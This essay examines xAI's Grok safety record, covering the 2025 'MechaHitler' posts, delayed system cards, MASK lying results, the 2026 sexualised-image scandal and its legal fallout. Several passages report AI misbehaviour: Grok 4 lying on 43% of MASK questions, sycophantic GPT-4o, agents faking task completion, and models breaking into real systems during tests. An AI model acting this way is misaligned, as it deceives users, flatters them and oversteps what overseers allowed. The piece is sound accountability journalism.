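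xAI had also made a promise. It wasn't part of the voluntary commitments that several companies made at the White House in July 2023, which covered reports on major new models. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include disclosing what a model can do, which uses are inappropriate and how the company assessed the risks. By May 2025 it had missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework, as Newton noted at the foot of his column.

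xAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed or would appear. The closest thing to a reply came from Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI. He denied that xAI had done no safety testing and said it had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4, but he gave no results. Some critics had at least hinted that xAI did no testing, and his statement answers them, but it doesn't answer Marks's questions about what the tests were and how well xAI had done them.

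TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI* describes public criticism from other researchers at both companies and elsewhere, some of it as strong as "completely irresponsible". Some of these critics plainly had a commercial interest in xAI looking bad. One acknowledged this in a post that Al-Sibai quotes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*: "I didn’t want to post on Grok safety since I work at a competitor". The same post insisted that "it’s not about competition". Anyone could check whether xAI had published a system card, so readers don't have to trust the critics' motives on that point. Their commercial interest matters more for words like "reckless", which imply that their own employers behave much better.

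A system card would almost certainly not have prevented the "MechaHitler" posts. They appeared a day before the Grok 4 launch, and Nolan attributes them to an earlier version. Newton later wrote in Platformer's *Grok is on the rocks* (2025) that Grok 4 produced them "immediately upon release", but the dates support Nolan's account, unless xAI had quietly put a newer model behind the bot before the launch. In any case, xAI blamed a later change to the software around the model, which a report on the model's pre-release tests wouldn't cover.

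On his first attempt, Willison saw Grok 4 search for Musk's views, so anyone at xAI who had asked it a few contentious questions before the launch would probably have seen the same thing. A system card would have been an obvious place to report it. Either nobody at xAI asked such questions, or somebody did and didn't think the searches were a problem.

### Was xAI an exception?

The case that xAI was unusually careless is strong. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published safety information about their most powerful models, and xAI had published no test results for its own. In the same week that xAI launched Ani, OpenAI was holding back a model whose weights it planned to release publicly, in order to test it further. *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot melts down*, a Guardian column, credits those three rivals with "far superior control" of their products. (The US Department of Defense evidently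 didn't see this as decisive. On 14 July it gave all four companies contracts worth up to $200 million each.)

xAI's record also made it harder to put July down to bad luck. "Three (escalating) times is enemy action," wrote Mowshowitz in *No, Grok, No*, counting the failures of February, May and July. He was adapting an old line about coincidence, and there's no need to suspect sabotage to see his point. All three involved instructions that reached the public bot without an effective check, and the third came after xAI had promised better review.

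On the other side, nothing that led to the episode was unique to xAI. Every large chatbot has a system prompt, companies edit these prompts constantly, and nobody can fully predict the effect of an edit. Tests catch only some of the faults. Going by counts Mei and colleagues made in late August, the @grok bot was answering about 630,000 posts a day. If one reply in 10,000 went badly wrong, the bot would post about 60 bad replies a day in public, with people hunting for them. A test of 1,000 typical posts would have about a 90% chance of missing the fault.

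This had also happened in April 2025 at OpenAI, which had many more safety staff. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people absurdly and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In early May the company wrote that the update had done well on its standard tests and that users in a small trial had seemed to like it, but that some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and its pre-release checks included no specific test for flattery.

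The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that pre-release tests can miss a serious fault, and that staff can overrule a correct hunch because the numbers look fine. It's weaker evidence that a few lines of text can cause a disaster. Newton mentioned the flattering ChatGPT just before complaining that AI companies can't stop tinkering with their system prompts, but OpenAI traced the problem mainly to changes in how it had trained the model, including its use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also didn't react faster than xAI, since the faulty GPT-4o was live for days and the restored Grok instructions for 16 hours.

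The comparison still excuses xAI less than it might seem to. Flattery is easy to miss because people enjoy it, and a tester who gets a compliment may mark the answer as good. Testers are much less likely to miss praise for Hitler. The 1,000 typical posts are also too lenient a test, because competent testers look for failures, and trying to get a chatbot to sound like a Nazi is one of the first things they'd do, especially if it answers strangers on X. Running a dozen hostile threads through the updated system might have been enough to reveal the problem. Ani is harder to attribute to bad luck, since no test missed anything there.

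xAI's competitors had safety failures too, so the Guardian column's praise for their "robust guardrails" is somewhat too generous. Google and OpenAI had both released models before the system cards were ready. The Future of Life Institute found in its summer 2025 safety index, which Nolan cites, that no major company was dealing adequately with the risks of advanced AI. Newton's column on Missouri links to an experiment in The Atlantic in which Google's Gemini exchanged sexual messages with a user who claimed to be 13.

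Newton's emphasis shifted over these months. In May he was writing about an industry that changes its products without telling users, with Grok as the crudest example. In "Grok is on the rocks" he blamed Musk's "constant tampering and obsession with anti-wokeness" for a series of "comical, unforced errors". The two views are compatible. If any edit to a chatbot's instructions carries a small risk of something awful, a company that keeps editing them to shift the bot's politics, and checks the results less carefully than its rivals, will have such failures more often.

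## What happened to Grok and to safety practices afterwards

Six days after the "MechaHitler" posts, xAI announced a contract worth up to $200 million to develop AI tools for the US Department of Defense. According to *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot melts down*, xAI was looking for money wherever it could get it, including $2 billion from SpaceX. The award is weak evidence about Grok's safety, because contracts like these take longer than six days to arrange, and the department had presumably chosen xAI and the three rivals that got the same deal before 8 July. The department didn't postpone xAI's contract after the posts, though, so they didn't hurt the company there. xAI's handling of Grok over the next year and a half is better evidence of whether the company was unusually careless or had an accident that any AI company might have.

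### The "politically incorrect" line returns

In September 2025 The New York Times published a test of how xAI's edits had changed Grok's politics. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters repeatedly asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used at a different date. Since the questions stayed the same, a consistent shift in the answers probably came from the prompt.

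xAI could change Grok's political answers a lot with a sentence, but it couldn't control the change precisely, and the answers didn't always move in the direction Musk wanted. Grok's answer on the number of genders went from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two on 11 July, when it described the other idea as "subjective fluff". By then more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third had moved to the left, according to a passage from the Times in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Most of those that moved left were on social issues.

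The Times also found that a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers was back on 15 July, days after xAI's apology and a week after the company had removed it on the night of the posts. That was a quick return, though defensible if xAI trusted its own ablations, from which it had concluded that other lines were to blame.

A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This weakens Musk's complaint about "garbage" in the foundation model, at least if he meant left-wing garbage. It doesn't show how the model would have behaved without those instructions in a thread full of neo-Nazis. The Times's method also can't show what caused the "MechaHitler" posts, because the deprecated instructions weren't in xAI's public files, so the reporters presumably couldn't test them.

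Grok also began deferring to its owner again. Around the release of Grok 4.1 in November, users found that it ranked Musk as "the world's top human", four months after xAI had told it not to take its opinions from him.

### Grok 4's safety tests

Two weeks after the Grok 4 launch, an xAI employee wrote on X that the safety team "urgently need strong engineers/researchers". When someone asked, "xAI does safety?", the employee replied that the company was "working on it". xAI published the missing Grok 4 system card on 20 August, six weeks after it released the model.

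The biology results in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) are the most serious. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% or 71%, depending on the version, while human experts scored 22%. xAI called biology its "area of highest concern" and said it had added filters against bioweapons requests, but did not say when. The researchers who complained in July had a point, because xAI released a model with these abilities six weeks before telling the public about them.

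xAI also tested Grok 4 for lying, with a set of questions called MASK. A tester asks the model something in a situation where a false answer would be useful, asks again in a neutral setting to find out what it "believes", and compares the two. Grok 4 contradicted its own stated beliefs on 43% of the questions, even with an instruction to be honest in its system prompt.

xAI described instructions of this kind as its "primary safeguard" against lying, political bias and similar tendencies. This was an odd thing to rely on after July. If a faulty update can add bad lines to what the model reads, another could presumably drop the good ones. The card covers Grok 4 on the web and through the interface for programmers, but has no separate results for the @grok reply bot, and it doesn't mention the July posts.

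Microsoft's *Grok 4*, the model's catalogue entry on the Azure cloud service, supports the view that xAI was behind its rivals. Microsoft's own tests found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly. Grok 4 had a higher risk of harmful output and scored worse on resisting jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules). Companies rarely criticize products they are selling, so these findings are more convincing than criticism from xAI's competitors.

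xAI published its risk framework at the same time as the card. To release a model under the framework, xAI required it to lie on fewer than half of the MASK questions. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risks the rule was meant to address. It didn't bind xAI for long, either. A coda to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that a week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%. The company argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those may be decent reasons for a different limit on coding models, but xAI gave them only once a model had failed the existing one.

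xAI (2025) revised the framework on 30 December, in a version meant to comply with a Californian transparency law. It kept the limit on lying. It also has a stricter one for biology and chemistry, under which a model must answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions. Elsewhere in the framework xAI presents Grok's presence on X as a safety measure, because the public can see what the bot does and the company can watch and respond quickly. By that date users were already asking the bot to undress people.

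### The image scandal

The first cases had surfaced in May 2025, and by late December they had become a trend. A user would find a photograph of a woman on X, tag Grok and write something like "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted the altered picture in the thread, where the woman and everyone else could see it. Some users asked for transparent clothing, sexual poses or bruises, and some of the people in the pictures were children.

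Musk helped to popularise the feature by posting a picture of himself in a bikini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the following 11 days, including 23,000 of children. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* warns that this estimate may be too high, since the group couldn't tell whether a picture was already sexual before Grok edited it. The New York Times estimated more conservatively that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok generated between 31 December and 8 January were sexualised. The two estimates work out at roughly 11,000 and 8,000 images an hour, so this was about as bad by either one.

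Other image generators can produce such pictures too, but Grok's were "far more explicit" than those of the average accessible model, according to *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026). The requests also took no skill. In July xAI could point to a faulty update, but this time Grok spent weeks doing what people plainly asked, with a feature the owner was promoting. Justin Hendrix's *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*, in Tech Policy Press, cites a report in The Atlantic that xAI had loosened the restrictions on sexual content in Grok's system prompt that autumn.

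xAI did have rules against some of this. In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) had listed filters that reject requests for child sexual abuse material. Either the filters didn't cover edits to photographs on X or they missed a great many of them.

xAI first responded on 9 January by limiting the reply bot's image generation to paying subscribers, though anyone could still use X's "Edit image" button or the separate Grok app. A paywall reduces the number of people who can make such pictures, but xAI then earns money from those who still do. On 14 January the company announced that X users could no longer put real people in revealing clothes, but verified X users and users of the app still could. In March xAI restricted image generation in the app to subscribers as well. People were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok in June.

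*Hard Fork* covered the scandal on 9 January 2026 in *Grok's Undressing Scandal + Claude Code Capers*. Roose and Newton interviewed Kate Conger, who covers X for the Times, about how the targets and their families were responding and whether anyone would act. A quotation displayed with the episode describes the tool as a way to denigrate women and "push them out of the conversation". The listing doesn't identify the speaker, who may well be Conger, so the quotation can't be attributed to the hosts.

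Newton did comment elsewhere that month, after some outlets quoted a remorseful post by Grok as if it were a statement from xAI. A user had asked Grok to write the apology, and in many other replies it was defiant. In User Mag's *Is anyone going to take accountability*, Newton expressed "some sympathy for the reporters", because xAI had answered their enquiries with an automatic "Legacy Media Lies" and Grok's reply was all they had. That is fair to the reporters, but treating Grok's post as a company statement also meant that nobody at xAI had to explain anything.

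### Investigations and lawsuits

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia and the Philippines soon did the same. All three restored access within about three weeks, the last two after promises of new safeguards. Britain's media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. British and Irish data protection authorities opened investigations in February. By early March Irish police had 244 investigations open, about half of them related to child sexual abuse material.

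French investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. Their inquiry began with X's algorithms and handling of data, and had since expanded to Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to a hearing in April, which Musk didn't attend. Neither the search nor the summonses established that anyone broke the law. In June, Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

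The claims in the lawsuits are allegations. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January over sexualised pictures of her, including one based on a photograph from her childhood. xAI countersued, alleging that she had violated its terms of service, according to Futurism. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, the British MP Jess Asato in June and the state of New Mexico in December 2026.

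xAI's defenders made this an argument about censorship. Amanpour and Company's *When AI Harassment Goes Mainstream* (2026) summarises the position of Musk and President Trump as being that attempts to regulate the site would attack free speech. That argument has some force against a ban on all of X, which Britain's prime minister had said was possible. It has much less against a rule that a company's own bot mustn't undress strangers, because the woman in the photograph is the one who risks being driven off the site. SpaceX later took the matter seriously enough to warn investors about it. In the documents for its share offering it listed Grok's "spicy" mode as a risk, according to Edser, in *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*, although such lists are long and lawyers write them to be on the safe side.

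### Safety reports for the 2026 models

xAI now publishes its cards much sooner. It launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and dated the card 14 July. The card for Grok 4.6 carries the date of the launch, 12 August.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports a result directly relevant to the "MechaHitler" posts. xAI used an automated tool to put the model in invented situations where somebody wanted help with misuse. When the system prompt encouraged cooperation, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4 and 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes the rise to the model's improved ability to follow system prompts. That improvement also makes the model more likely to follow bad instructions, which xAI blamed for the posts in July 2025. The company deserves credit for publishing this result. However, three months after the scandal, the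 card reports no tests of the image tool, which it names as part of the product.

xAI was using the name SpaceXAI by the time it published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), which is mainly about what the model can do. Coding tests come first and take up far more room than the sections on lying and bias. The reported lying rate is 0.67%, but this isn't comparable with Grok 4's 43% because xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as a lie. The card also gives a rate of 20.4% for political bias. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has sections on lying and flattery but no longer has one on bias, even though the company's owner had often complained about biased chatbots.

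Neither model was available on X when its card came out, so the cards describe a product for programmers and office workers. Outsiders were still finding problems that the cards didn't cover. On the date of the Grok 4.5 card, a researcher reported that xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, was uploading users' entire code repositories, including passwords, even if users had switched off data sharing. xAI stopped the uploads later that day.

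### Failures at other companies

Companies with longer safety reports also had failures in 2026, some of them arguably more dangerous than offensive posts. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves. Its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or to appear to have finished them. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios.

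The clearest examples came that summer. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI had a case involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR investigated that case in August, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

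Roose and Newton took up the subject on 7 August, in one of their last episodes at the Times. The episode was about the industry, whereas the show's story about an out-of-control chatbot a year earlier had been about xAI. Their guest was METR's president, Chris Painter, and CNAS's *The White House's Secret AI Rules + the State of Model Alignment* (2026) describes the conversation as covering new incidents of agents "gone rogue" and how to control such models.

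In both the Anthropic incidents and xAI's account of July 2025, a mistake in the set-up around a model exposed behaviour that testing should have caught. A detailed system card evidently doesn't prevent that. But xAI said its fault was independent of the language model, while Anthropic blamed both the configuration and Claude, which had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic also published its own account of what went wrong during its tests, whereas Grok's failures happened publicly on X, where users usually noticed them before xAI did.
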